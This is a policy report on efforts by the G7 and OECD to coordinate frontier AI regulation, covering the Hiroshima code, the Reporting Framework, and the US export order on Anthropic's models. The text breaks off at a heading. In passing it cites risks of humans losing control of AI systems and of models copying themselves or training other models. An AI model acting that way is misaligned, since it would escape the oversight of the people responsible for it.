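# Coordinating frontier AI regulation among democracies: the G7 Hiroshima process and the prospects for a shared regulatory platform

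## Frontier AI, the G7 and what a shared regulatory platform would be

At the Group of Seven (G7) summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, President Emmanuel Macron urged the world's wealthy democracies to regulate advanced artificial intelligence together. A handful of companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI models, which people use all over the world. National laws generally apply only within a country's borders, so governments write separate rules for a technology that most of them import.

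Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, wanted "a platform for discussion and cooperation between a number of democracies" that would also set common standards. According to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the same meeting for a similar "international forum" to establish accepted standards for testing and give impartial analysis of risks. By early December 2026 the G7 had set up neither.

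Broadly defined, a shared regulatory platform is any standing arrangement through which several governments set, apply or recognise common requirements for frontier AI models. Common standards would qualify if governments used them, but regular discussion alone would not.

### Frontier AI models

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, launched a week before the Évian summit, were frontier models in June 2026. They will stop being frontier models once enough others overtake them. This makes the category awkward for lawmakers, because a fixed technical threshold in a statute will eventually cover ordinary products.

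Governments single these models out because of what they might do or help someone to do. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026) summarises a statement that France issued after an online meeting of G7 digital ministers on 20 October 2026. The statement describes two groups of risks. The first is cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could end in people losing control of a system. The second is deliberate misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release.

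There is also a commercial argument for a common approach. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, points out that without one, large technology firms must meet eight different sets of rules, one for each G7 country and one for the EU. That gives companies a reason to want a single rulebook, though not necessarily a strict one. Governments outside the United States also worry about depending on foreign AI, even though the other six G7 countries all have AI developers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, told the leaders at Évian that democracies should aim to produce not only the most capable AI but also the second most capable, a position China currently holds.

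### Who could do the coordinating

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. It has no treaty, no permanent secretariat and no power to make law. B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) describes it as a group that mainly coordinates policy and exchanges views. The presidency rotates each year, and the holder hosts the meetings and proposes the agenda. France holds it in 2026. The United States takes over in 2027, as *Рубио привёз на G7 повестку Трампа* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, notes.

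The G7 produces declarations, and a joint declaration needs every member's agreement. The leaders unanimously adopted nine at Évian, none with frontier AI in its title. France wanted a high-level G7 group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents. But the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told her country's Senate that Washington would not join a statement with the other six, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety*, which relays reporting by Politico Europe. France therefore published the October text on its own authority as chair, and the high-level group is only an option in it. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reported that the ministers had "agreed" to strengthen cooperation, which makes the result sound firmer than it was.

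G7 members tend to keep their promises. Kirton, of the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, puts their compliance with the AI and quantum-computing commitments of past summits at 74%, and at 91% for the digital commitments of the 2025 summit, with the United States at 84%. These figures are encouraging, but governments draft the commitments themselves and can choose ones they expect to meet, so a high score is compatible with modest promises. The scores also measure what governments did, and a G7 commitment does not bind companies until a legislature turns it into law.

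Unlike the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a founding treaty, a permanent staff in Paris and the power to bind its members. It has nearly forty member countries, most of them wealthy, including all of the G7 but not China. A 1981 decision by its council obliges members to accept one another's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed OECD methods. The OECD has been more cautious on AI, and its 2019 AI Principles are a non-binding recommendation.

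The OECD does much of a secretariat's work for the G7. The G7 (2025) ministerial declaration from Montréal calls it a "knowledge partner". It hosts the Global Partnership on AI, a research and policy initiative that France and Canada started. It also runs the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire in which developers publicly report how they apply the voluntary Code of Conduct of the G7's Hiroshima process. Lawfare traces that process to Japan's G7 presidency in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT had made AI a higher priority.

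The G20 consists of nineteen countries, including China, India, Brazil and Russia, which are not in the G7, together with the EU and the African Union. Like the G7, it works by consensus and cannot make law, but it has changed regulation before. After the 2008 financial crisis, its leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations that national authorities decide whether to apply.

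Several governments now have that precedent in mind for AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability board" along the same lines. The country's AI minister, Evan Solomon, would not say on 3 December whether anyone had confirmed that the board would exist, according to Karadeglija (2026), *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent*. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The G20's breadth makes this plan difficult. The compact would need the approval of both the United States and China, according to a Politico analysis relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

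Finally, there are the AI summits, which have no fixed membership. The host chooses whom to invite, and each guest decides whether to sign the final statement. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Bletchley dealt with extreme risks from the most advanced systems. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* credits it with establishing the expert panel behind the International AI Safety Report, which was meant to build a scientific consensus about those risks. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* describes a marked shift at Paris from safety towards the adoption of AI.

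The summits have produced reports, company pledges and declarations, but no obligations. The declaration from the AI Action Summit in Paris describes the earlier commitments as voluntary. It had many signatories but lacked important ones. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) lists China among the signatories, while the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

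### Degrees of coordination

The word "platform" can describe most levels of coordination between governments. The table lists arrangements from loosest to tightest.

| Degree | What a government gives up | An example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Some secrecy about incidents and weaknesses at home | Aviation: the country that investigates an air accident sends its report to the countries that registered and built the aircraft |
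| Common reporting form | Its own choice of questions and format | Medicines: companies apply for approval in the United States, the EU and Japan with one "Common Technical Document" |
| Common evaluation methods | Its own choice of tests, though not its own verdict | Chemicals: laboratories in many countries follow the OECD's Test Guidelines |
| Mutual recognition | The chance to repeat another country's check | Aviation: the American and European regulators accept much of each other's certification of aircraft |
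| Common floor in law | The freedom to require less than the minimum | Banking: the Basel Committee's standard asks banks for capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets |
| Joint regulator | The final decision in individual cases | Banking: the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks of the euro area |

These steps are listed in order of increasing commitment. Countries do not have to take them in sequence, but some steps depend on others. A government is unlikely to accept a foreign test result if it does not know how the laboratory ran the test, which is why the OECD needed guidelines for testing chemicals before its members could accept one another's data.

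Countries can set common minimum standards without an international lawmaker, as they do in banking. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, has no legal authority. Its members agree on minimum standards, and each country then writes them into its own law, often with additions. In principle, the G7 could set minimum standards for frontier AI in the same way. The European Central Bank is a much less promising model because its powers rest on EU treaties, and nothing comparable binds Japan or Canada to the United States.

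Regulators can also withdraw recognition in practice when trust fails. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, the European regulator reviewed the aircraft itself before letting it fly again, rather than relying solely on the American review.

Existing AI arrangements are near the top of the table. The Reporting Framework is a common reporting form that companies fill in voluntarily. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government institutes that test AI models, works on common evaluation methods. GMF's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* describes the network's aim as strengthening the science that underpins evaluation.

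A newer text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), would go somewhat further in the same direction. It came out of a meeting that Macron hosted on 9 November and commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, collect them in a public repository and strengthen early warning of serious incidents, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Six governments and ten companies backed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed, and it is not yet clear how anyone would enforce it.

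Canada's proposed board is harder to classify. Solomon has said that it would evaluate AI models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, but the Financial Stability Board, on which it is supposedly based, only monitors and recommends. The board would amount to a common testing service if governments could ignore a bad result, but if a bad result blocked a release, it would be close to a joint regulator and governments would be giving up far more authority.

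### Interoperability, harmonisation and mutual recognition

Diplomatic texts use these three words loosely, sometimes as synonyms. Bicycle helmet testing can illustrate the differences. Suppose country A tests helmets by dropping them from two metres onto a flat steel plate, while country B drops them from a metre and a half onto a kerb-shaped edge. A manufacturer that wants to sell in both countries must pass both tests and deal with two authorities.

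Harmonisation means making the rules the same. If A and B agree on one drop height and one surface, a single helmet design will satisfy both, although B may still insist on doing the test itself. Mutual recognition is an agreement by which one country accepts another's test, audit or approval as meeting its own requirement. A and B keep their different drop tests, but each admits any helmet the other has approved. Interoperability requires less than either, only that separate rules fit together well enough for the same work to serve under both. A and B define an impact in the same way and accept the same form of laboratory report, so the manufacturer can send one file to both authorities. Each authority still applies its own rule and makes its own decision.

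For a frontier model, the equivalent of a helmet's drop test might be a test of whether the model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Harmonisation would give every country the same test and the same pass mark. This is efficient if the test is good, but if it misses a danger, every country misses it at once, and methods for testing AI are still new. Under mutual recognition, Japan might accept a British evaluation without repeating it, but developers could then take their models to the most lenient examiner. Interoperability avoids both problems, but developers must satisfy several regulators, any of which could reject the model.

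Unlike a helmet, an AI model can change after it is tested, because its developer can update it every few weeks. An approval would therefore need a rule about when it expires.

Mutual recognition also needs each side to have an approval, or at least a requirement, that the other can recognise. In the United States, much of the relevant law comes from the states. GMF notes that California and New York have similar laws on how openly developers must describe their safety practices. It is therefore not obvious whose judgement a foreign government would be recognising.

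### Four positions and four disputed questions

There are four main positions on what to do. Japan's government wants to build on the Hiroshima process, which its minister Hisayuki Fujii presented to the G7 in October as a common foundation that already works. A second camp favours a coalition led by the United States. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one at Évian. Others would start on common safety rules with whichever countries are willing, without waiting for Washington. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that Hungary's technology minister urged the EU to initiate an international agreement. The Trump administration prefers national rules and no new international body, and Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026) reports that it used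 a G20 meeting in September to warn other countries against the European approach. Much of the disagreement is about four questions. The first is whether voluntary commitments change what AI developers do, because if they do not, the Hiroshima process has little to build on. The others are whether national rules already differ too much to be joined into a common standard, whether rivalry between the United States and the EU rules out a common regime, and whether rules among democracies can work without China, whose developers would remain outside them.

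## The case for building on the Hiroshima process

Japan's government, the OECD and the G7's digital ministers would build on the existing Hiroshima process. It has given the G7 a code of conduct that the United States, the EU and Japan have all accepted, and a questionnaire through which developers can show how they follow it. Supporters want more developers to fill in the questionnaire and the OECD to keep the questions up to date. Reporting would stay voluntary and each country would keep its own law, so nobody would have to negotiate a treaty or set up an agency.

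Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, made this case on 9 November 2026 at the meeting that produced the Paris Call. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reproduces her summary of what she told the other leaders. She argued that countries could share the goal of safe frontier AI and still differ on how to reach it, including how to supervise developers. She promised to encourage other countries to make effective use of the Hiroshima process. Japan is also reviewing its own AI law, so she evidently does not see the process as a substitute for legislation.

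The OECD's argument is more practical. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* describes a February 2026 event in New Delhi where participants discussed how voluntary frameworks could complement national policies. The hope is that governments and companies will learn faster from one another, and that national approaches will converge where safety and rights most require it. A voluntary framework also has the advantage of being quick to revise. The OECD replaced the first version of its questionnaire in under sixteen months, while lawmakers can take years to amend a statute. But Microsoft and Infosys co-hosted the event with the OECD and a Japanese ministry. Both companies have promised to report under the framework, and companies have an obvious reason to prefer a voluntary system.

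The political argument is probably stronger. Few other texts on AI safety have the support of both the Biden and Trump administrations as well as the EU and Japan. The Biden administration endorsed the code in 2023. In May 2026, with Donald Trump in office, the G7's digital ministers adopted a joint declaration praising the Reporting Framework, five months before the United States declined to join a statement on frontier AI.

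Japan also has its own interest in building on the Hiroshima process. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 points out that countries would compete again over who designs and leads a new international body, whereas Japan can offer the Hiroshima process as it is.

### Principles and a code

G7 leaders launched the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. They asked their ministers to discuss generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and to report by the end of the year.

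The ministers met online on 7 September. According to a summary by Japan's Cabinet Office, they used an OECD report to identify shared risks, including disinformation and threats to privacy, intellectual property and safety. They described a code of conduct for developers as one of the most urgent tasks and outlined principles for it. The EU and the United States had already announced plans for a voluntary transatlantic code, which was soon absorbed into the G7's work.

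On 30 October the leaders published eleven guiding principles and the Code of Conduct, which gives more detailed advice on how to put each principle into action. By December the ministers had assembled a "comprehensive policy framework" in four parts: the OECD report, the guiding principles, the code, and joint projects such as research on identifying AI-generated disinformation. They also added a twelfth principle, on responsible use, and extended the principles to everyone who supplies or uses advanced AI, though the code still applies only to developers.

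The G7 published the eleven actions as a single list. The table groups them by purpose.

| Purpose | Actions, with their numbers in the code |
|---|---|
| Finding and reducing risks | (1) Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, before and after release. (2) Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release. (6) Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. |
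| Informing others | (3) Publish the capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses of advanced systems. (4) Share information and report incidents to other developers, governments and researchers. (5) Write, follow and disclose policies for governance and risk management. |
| Protecting information | (7) Help users to identify AI-generated content, for example with watermarks. (11) Control the data that goes into systems, and protect personal data and intellectual property. |
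| Longer-term work | (8) Prioritise research on safety and on risks to society. (9) Prioritise systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education. (10) Support international technical standards. |

Most of what matters for frontier models is in the first action. Under it, developers should test their systems by several methods, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The accompanying advice lists dangers to look for, among them help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list was fairly far-sighted for 2023 and covers much of what the G7 ministers were still discussing three years later.

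However, the code sets no pass marks. In the helmet example, manufacturers should test their helmets, but each chooses the drop height and the surface and decides whether its own helmet is good enough. Two developers could run very different tests, reach opposite conclusions about similar models and both claim to follow the code.

The code also sets no threshold of computing power or capability. It is for developers of "advanced AI systems", including the most advanced general-purpose models. The lack of a threshold keeps the code from going out of date, but it leaves developers to decide whether their own systems are advanced enough to be covered.

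Governments have similar freedom, because the text lets each jurisdiction apply the actions in its own way. The EU can require by law what the United States only recommends, and both can truthfully say they support the code. This is how the G7 governments agreed on it within six months. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they would agree on anything stricter.

### How the Reporting Framework works

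In 2023 nobody had a systematic way to find out which developers were following the code. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 members asked the OECD to find a way to monitor adoption. According to the OECD, ministers committed to this in their Trento Declaration and leaders repeated the commitment at their Apulia summit. The OECD ran a pilot in mid-2024 and opened the Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025.

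Developers that would fill in the form helped to design it. The OECD's task force included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with a French national testing laboratory and SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how companies manage AI risks. The developers' involvement probably made the form easier to use, but it also gave them an opportunity to keep out questions they did not want to answer.

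A developer that wants to take part fills in an online form. The questions follow the code's eleven actions and cover topics such as how the organisation assesses risks, handles incidents and shares information. The OECD then publishes the answers on its public AI website. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes this as a standardised way for organisations to demonstrate their alignment with the code, but the answers are self-reported.

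Suppose a developer tests whether its new models would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Its report might explain how it classifies this risk, when it runs the tests, whether outside experts take part and what it does if a result is worrying. A customer could compare the answer with a competitor's, and a journalist could later check whether the company did what it described. But neither would necessarily learn how the latest model performed, because the form mainly covers an organisation's practices. Developers often publish test results separately when they release a model, in whatever format they like.

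OECD analysts also study the reports as a group. Their first review, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, compared 20 organisations on subjects including risk management, transparency and safety research. No government has to read the reports or the review, or act on a poor answer.

The framework has no fines and no auditors. If a developer does not report, the only consequence is that it is missing from a website. That might embarrass a firm that sells to governments and large businesses, but it would hardly trouble one that does not care about its reputation for safety.

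Some evidence suggests that companies benefit from reporting. According to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, participants told the OECD that reporting helped them build expertise and coordinate internally. That is plausible, since answering the questions presumably requires a company's legal, security and research teams to talk to one another. But this is the companies' own testimony, and it is harder to tell whether reporting changes how they treat dangerous models.

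The reporting schedule is a further weakness for frontier AI. The OECD accepts reports at any time but invites organisations to update them only once a year, and a developer could release several models between updates. An annual report can describe how a company plans to respond to a serious incident, but it is no use for warning other governments that one is happening.

### Version 2.0 and small firms

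The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, the day before the G7's digital ministers met in Paris. Organisations from seven countries had tried it out in a pilot. OECD (2026) lists four main changes:

- The form is simpler and more structured, mainly to help small and medium-sized enterprises.
- Model developers, application developers and deployers, which are organisations that use AI systems in their work, each concentrate on the questions that fit their role.
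- Organisations can refer to tools in an existing OECD catalogue and add new ones.
- The questions take account of newer technology, including agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks of several steps with little supervision.

The emphasis on small firms looks odd in a process that began with the most advanced systems. The organisations that promised to use version 2.0 include a preparatory school, the operator of the Paris metro and Zalando, an online fashion retailer. None of them is likely to build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. They may have good reasons to explain how they use AI, but their reports will not reveal much about frontier risks.

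Separating the roles reduces this problem. With a single questionnaire, the OECD would have had to choose between questions too technical for a retailer and ones too easy for OpenAI. Now it can ask model developers about testing, and retailers about how they choose and supervise the systems they buy. The questions about agents are more relevant to the largest developers than to most of the newcomers.

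The new focus therefore need not weaken the framework for frontier models, as long as the questions for model developers remain demanding. But it makes the total number of participants a poor measure of success. If fifty small firms joined and one leading developer left, the total would rise sharply while the framework became less useful for frontier safety. The OECD could solve this fairly easily by counting and analysing model developers separately in its reviews.

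### Who has reported

The number of participants has grown by 24%, from 25 organisations in the first round to 31 under version 2.0. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives the final first-round figure, and 春夏冬 reports that answers from 31 organisations were available on 2 October 2026. The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025 and covered 20 in its review. Measuring from the initial 19 would put growth at more than 60%, but that leaves out the rest of the first round. Seven Japanese companies took part in both rounds, so the growth has come from elsewhere.

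In May the OECD announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version, and its published list names 55. It encouraged them to report by 1 September if they wanted to be in the next review. A month later, 31 reports were available, so at least 24 of the listed organisations had no published report. Some may have been late, or the OECD may still have been processing their answers.

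Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the organisations that reported in the first round. For version 2.0, the OECD's list of pledges includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and Cohere. Anthropic, Meta, xAI and China's leading developers are not on it. They may still report, because an organisation can do so without first making a pledge. But Meta's absence is notable, since it helped to design the framework.

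Google's position is less clear. It is missing from the OECD's list, but Tunisie Focus' *Le groupe du G7 adopte une déclaration commune sur les enjeux*, relaying a Le Monde article, names Google among 56 companies that joined in May. The OECD lists 55, so it may have left Google out by mistake. The article calls all 56 "new", although some had already reported in 2025.

A good share of the leading Western developers have reported under the framework at least once. This is an achievement for a voluntary process, but a fragile one, because only a few companies build frontier models and each can stop reporting without giving a reason.

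### The Friends Group

Japan has tried to extend the process beyond the G7. In May 2024 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary association of countries that support the spirit of the process. The group had 66 members in March 2026 (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2026). By August it had 70, made up of 69 countries and the EU. Companies and international organisations can join a parallel Partners Community, which grew from 38 members in March to 52 in October.

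The Friends Group has met twice in person, both times in Tokyo. At the second meeting, on 15 and 16 March 2026, ministers and officials met representatives of companies from the Partners Community. The group's Action Plan 2026 dates from the same month. In May, the G7's digital ministers welcomed the plan and the group's efforts to recruit more developing countries. Japan's minister, Hisayuki Fujii, told his G7 colleagues in October that he wanted to use the group to spread the G7's values more widely.

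For a country without the staff to write its own rules for frontier AI, the group offers a ready-made text and some contact with the companies concerned. Widespread support could also make the code a natural starting point if more governments decide to legislate. Such support may also make the code more legitimate, because the G7 wrote it without the many non-member countries that use the technology.

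However, joining requires very little of a government, so the group is best understood as a diplomatic audience for the process. Members do not have to adopt the code in law or persuade their companies to report. 春夏冬 similarly argues that a wider membership does not by itself produce more reporting. The gap between 70 governments and 31 reporting organisations supports this view, although many of those countries have few developers of advanced AI who could report.

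### What the G7 ministers did in 2026

The digital ministers adopted a joint declaration in Paris on 29 May (G7, 2026). They praised the revised Reporting Framework as "a key multi-stakeholder platform to advance coherence" between different ways of assessing, reporting and reducing AI risks. They also promised to discuss with the OECD and members of the evaluation network how to make risk assessments easier to compare. The ministers committed only to discussions, but these could lead to common evaluation methods, which would go further than a common reporting form.

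The ministers' wording on risks was cautious. They mentioned design flaws, cybersecurity weaknesses and deliberate misuse, and promised a "pro-innovation approach" to dealing with them. They did not mention people losing control of AI systems, a danger that does appear in the statement France issued as chair in October. Comparing the two texts gives a rough idea of what all the G7 members could accept in May and how much further France wanted to go.

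春夏冬's account of the October statement follows a provisional translation by Japan's communications ministry. In this account, the statement describes a need for G7 members to coordinate how they understand risks and share information about incidents, and to make their approaches more alike. It says the G7 has a "unique role" in coordination between like-minded countries. It recommends existing bodies for the practical work: the OECD, the Reporting Framework, the evaluation network, the main standards organisations and national institutions. Developers and independent experts would cooperate voluntarily.

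This is close to Japan's position. The chair did not propose a new international organisation, and the Hiroshima process remained a basis for further cooperation. According to Jiji Press, the ministers also discussed rapid reporting of, and responses to, cyberattacks involving advanced AI. Rapid reporting would fill one of the most obvious gaps in an annual questionnaire.

A footnote to the statement lists four existing G7 channels through which members could coordinate.

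| Channel | Who takes part, or where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Prepares the digital ministers' work |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies and centres |
| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber experts from financial authorities, including finance ministries and central banks |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Part of the foreign ministers' work under the French presidency |

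But one incident could concern all four channels. If someone used a frontier model to attack banks in several countries, the financial authorities would worry about payments, the cybersecurity agencies would investigate the attack, and diplomats would have to decide what to do if another state was responsible. Digital ministries would probably know most about the model and its developer. The high-level group France suggested would help these channels work together, especially when a serious incident developed quickly. The G7 had not announced such a group by early December.

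The separate channels can still do useful work. Also in October, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors agreed to run tabletop exercises, in which officials rehearse their response to an imaginary attack using frontier AI. The News' *G7 finance leaders agree to simulate AI cyberattacks after IMF warning* reports that the organisers may invite banks, depending on the scenario. Deputies of the ministers and governors had already been discussing the idea, so the agreement did not result from the digital ministers' meeting. But it suggests that the G7 can agree on practical cooperation about frontier AI when the task is narrow and imposes no rules on developers.

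The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text, which lists the Hiroshima process first among the earlier efforts it builds on. Developers that signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, promised to disclose known risks and set up ways to shut models down, even during training. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. These commitments are more specific than much of the code, so supporters of the Hiroshima process can fairly claim that others are building on it.

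Yet Japan apparently did not sign. The Dutch government's list of signatories includes Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, but the list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits all three. The Dutch list consists of France and the eight governments whose leaders attended, according to ABC Color, so the Dutch may have confused attending with signing. ASCII.jp reports that Japan had not joined, and that Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, said the next day that the government was still considering its response and did not want to prejudge any particular approach. Japan seems to want flexibility even in responding to a text that gives its own process a prominent place.

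### A new agenda every year

A common objection to relying on the G7 is that its priorities change with the presidency. Japan made AI governance a central subject in 2023, and Italy continued that work in 2024 by developing the Reporting Framework. Canada had other priorities in 2025. At the Kananaskis summit that June, the leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity", which was mostly about getting governments and small businesses to use AI and about supplying the energy it needs. It said little about the dangers of frontier models.

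The ministers' meeting that December was similar. *Results of the G7 Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records two days of talks in Montréal on industry, digital technology and innovation. The ministers' declaration opens with their shared priorities of "economic competitiveness and prosperity". France then brought security back to the top of the agenda in 2026. A company or smaller government planning several years ahead could reasonably be unsure which G7 priorities to prepare for.

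The usual reply is that the OECD provides continuity, and Canada's year as president is good evidence of this. The OECD opened the Reporting Framework in February 2025, published the first reports in April and completed its first review, while G7 leaders were mainly interested in economic growth. The G7's digital ministers later credited Canada with helping to advance the framework. Once the OECD had the task, its staff could continue without a new decision at each summit.

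The American G7 presidency in 2027 will be a harder test. The G20, where the United States holds the presidency this year, gives one indication of how Washington might use the position. Adnkronos' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026) reports that innovation ministers, meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September, adopted three principles for emerging technologies, one of which urges countries not to introduce rules that would hinder companies' innovation.

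The Reporting Framework could probably survive a presidency with that outlook, because it imposes no rules. The Trump administration may find it useful as proof that companies can be open about their practices without new laws. France's proposed high-level group has much poorer prospects, because a presidency that does not want the G7 to coordinate on frontier AI can leave the subject off the agenda, and OECD officials cannot restore it.

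The OECD can keep collecting and publishing reports through an indifferent G7 presidency, but it cannot make ministers discuss the results or respond to an emergency. Its ability to preserve the framework is also limited because it took on the work at the request of the G7 members, and the United States belongs to both organisations. The OECD's next review will draw on the reports it received by 1 September 2026. If the review appears in 2027, the American G7 presidency will decide whether ministers discuss it.

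## The case for a coalition led by the United States

The OECD can invite AI developers to report on their work but can't compel them. The US government has legal power over most of the leading developers because they are American companies. Supporters of a US-led coalition want the government to use that power. Under their proposal, the United States and its allies would agree on rules for frontier AI, and countries that accepted the rules would get access to the best American models.

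Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a US-led coalition to the G7's leaders on 17 June 2026, at a closed lunch on the last day of the Évian summit. Five days earlier, the US government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, so everyone at the lunch was already thinking about access to American AI.

### The proposals at Évian

*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the heads of leading AI companies had never before joined a working session with G7 leaders. Most public information about what Amodei and Hassabis said comes from unnamed people who spoke to CNBC. Constantin notes that two of them described the call for a coalition.

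PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposed areas of cooperation included "structured access" to frontier models, which generally means that a developer or government decides who may use a model and for what. He also wanted a trade framework for chips and other critical components that would exclude China, and joint work on the risks of AI in cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence.

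Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead the coalition. His office did not respond to requests for comment, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition*. The reported agreement is therefore weaker than a public endorsement, and it is unclear what Carney thought the coalition should do.

Sam Altman proposed a narrower international forum. It would set testing standards, analyse risks and give countries a place to cooperate, according to ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*, which draws on a briefing by OpenAI. Such a forum would not need to control trade in chips, or even be led by the United States.

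But after the lunch, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, brought the two proposals closer together. He told reporters that the United States would lead the process and that common standards would be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models (Axios, *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, 2026). He also said that leaders from other countries accepted American leadership. However, OpenAI wanted the forum, and the leaders adopted no text about it.

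### Amodei's "entente"

Amodei had argued for a similar coalition, which he called an "entente", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A group of democracies would secure its supply chain, develop powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of the technology with more and more countries in return for their support. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. He hoped that even the adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the offer.

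Both versions exclude China from the chip trade. But in 2024 Amodei mainly described how democracies could stay ahead of authoritarian states, and in 2026 he gave more weight to what anyone might do with the models. This change is understandable, because Anthropic's Mythos models can find flaws in software, which is useful both for defending a bank's computers and for attacking them.

The essay also treated the democracies largely as one side, with a shared interest in distributing the benefits. By the time of the summit, the American government was withholding a model from its allies. The coalition Amodei had designed to keep technology from adversaries now also had to persuade the United States to share it with other members.

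### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said this included its own foreign employees. The letter did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*.

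Anthropic then switched both models off for all its customers, including Americans, saying it did so to make sure it complied. The company evidently had no quick way to check every user's nationality, and few online services would have one. Bitter adds that customers had no advance notice.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the letter as an export control directive. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The Commerce Department runs the American controls on most civilian technology, chiefly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, which would explain why the order covered people already living there. But someone who uses a model online receives only its answers, and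 the model stays on the company's computers. The order therefore went well beyond a typical export restriction, and Greenberg Traurig calls it an escalation.

The government gave national security as its reason. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the department had mentioned only a vague risk that someone could get around the models' safeguards. At least 100 AI executives, cybersecurity experts and academics wrote to the administration with their concerns. The National reports that President Trump called Anthropic "radical left" and "woke" in a social media post, which weakened his government's case. Allies could reasonably wonder whether they had lost access because of a security risk or a quarrel between the president and a company.

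The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), which reproduces an Axios article, reports that Fable returned and that Anthropic kept expanding Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos. The company had planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. But the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

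OpenAI was also affected that month, as Anthropic had been. In late June, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of "trusted partners" at the government's request and told the government who the partners were. OpenAI called this a short-term step and said it did not want such releases to become the norm.

### What the leaders adopted

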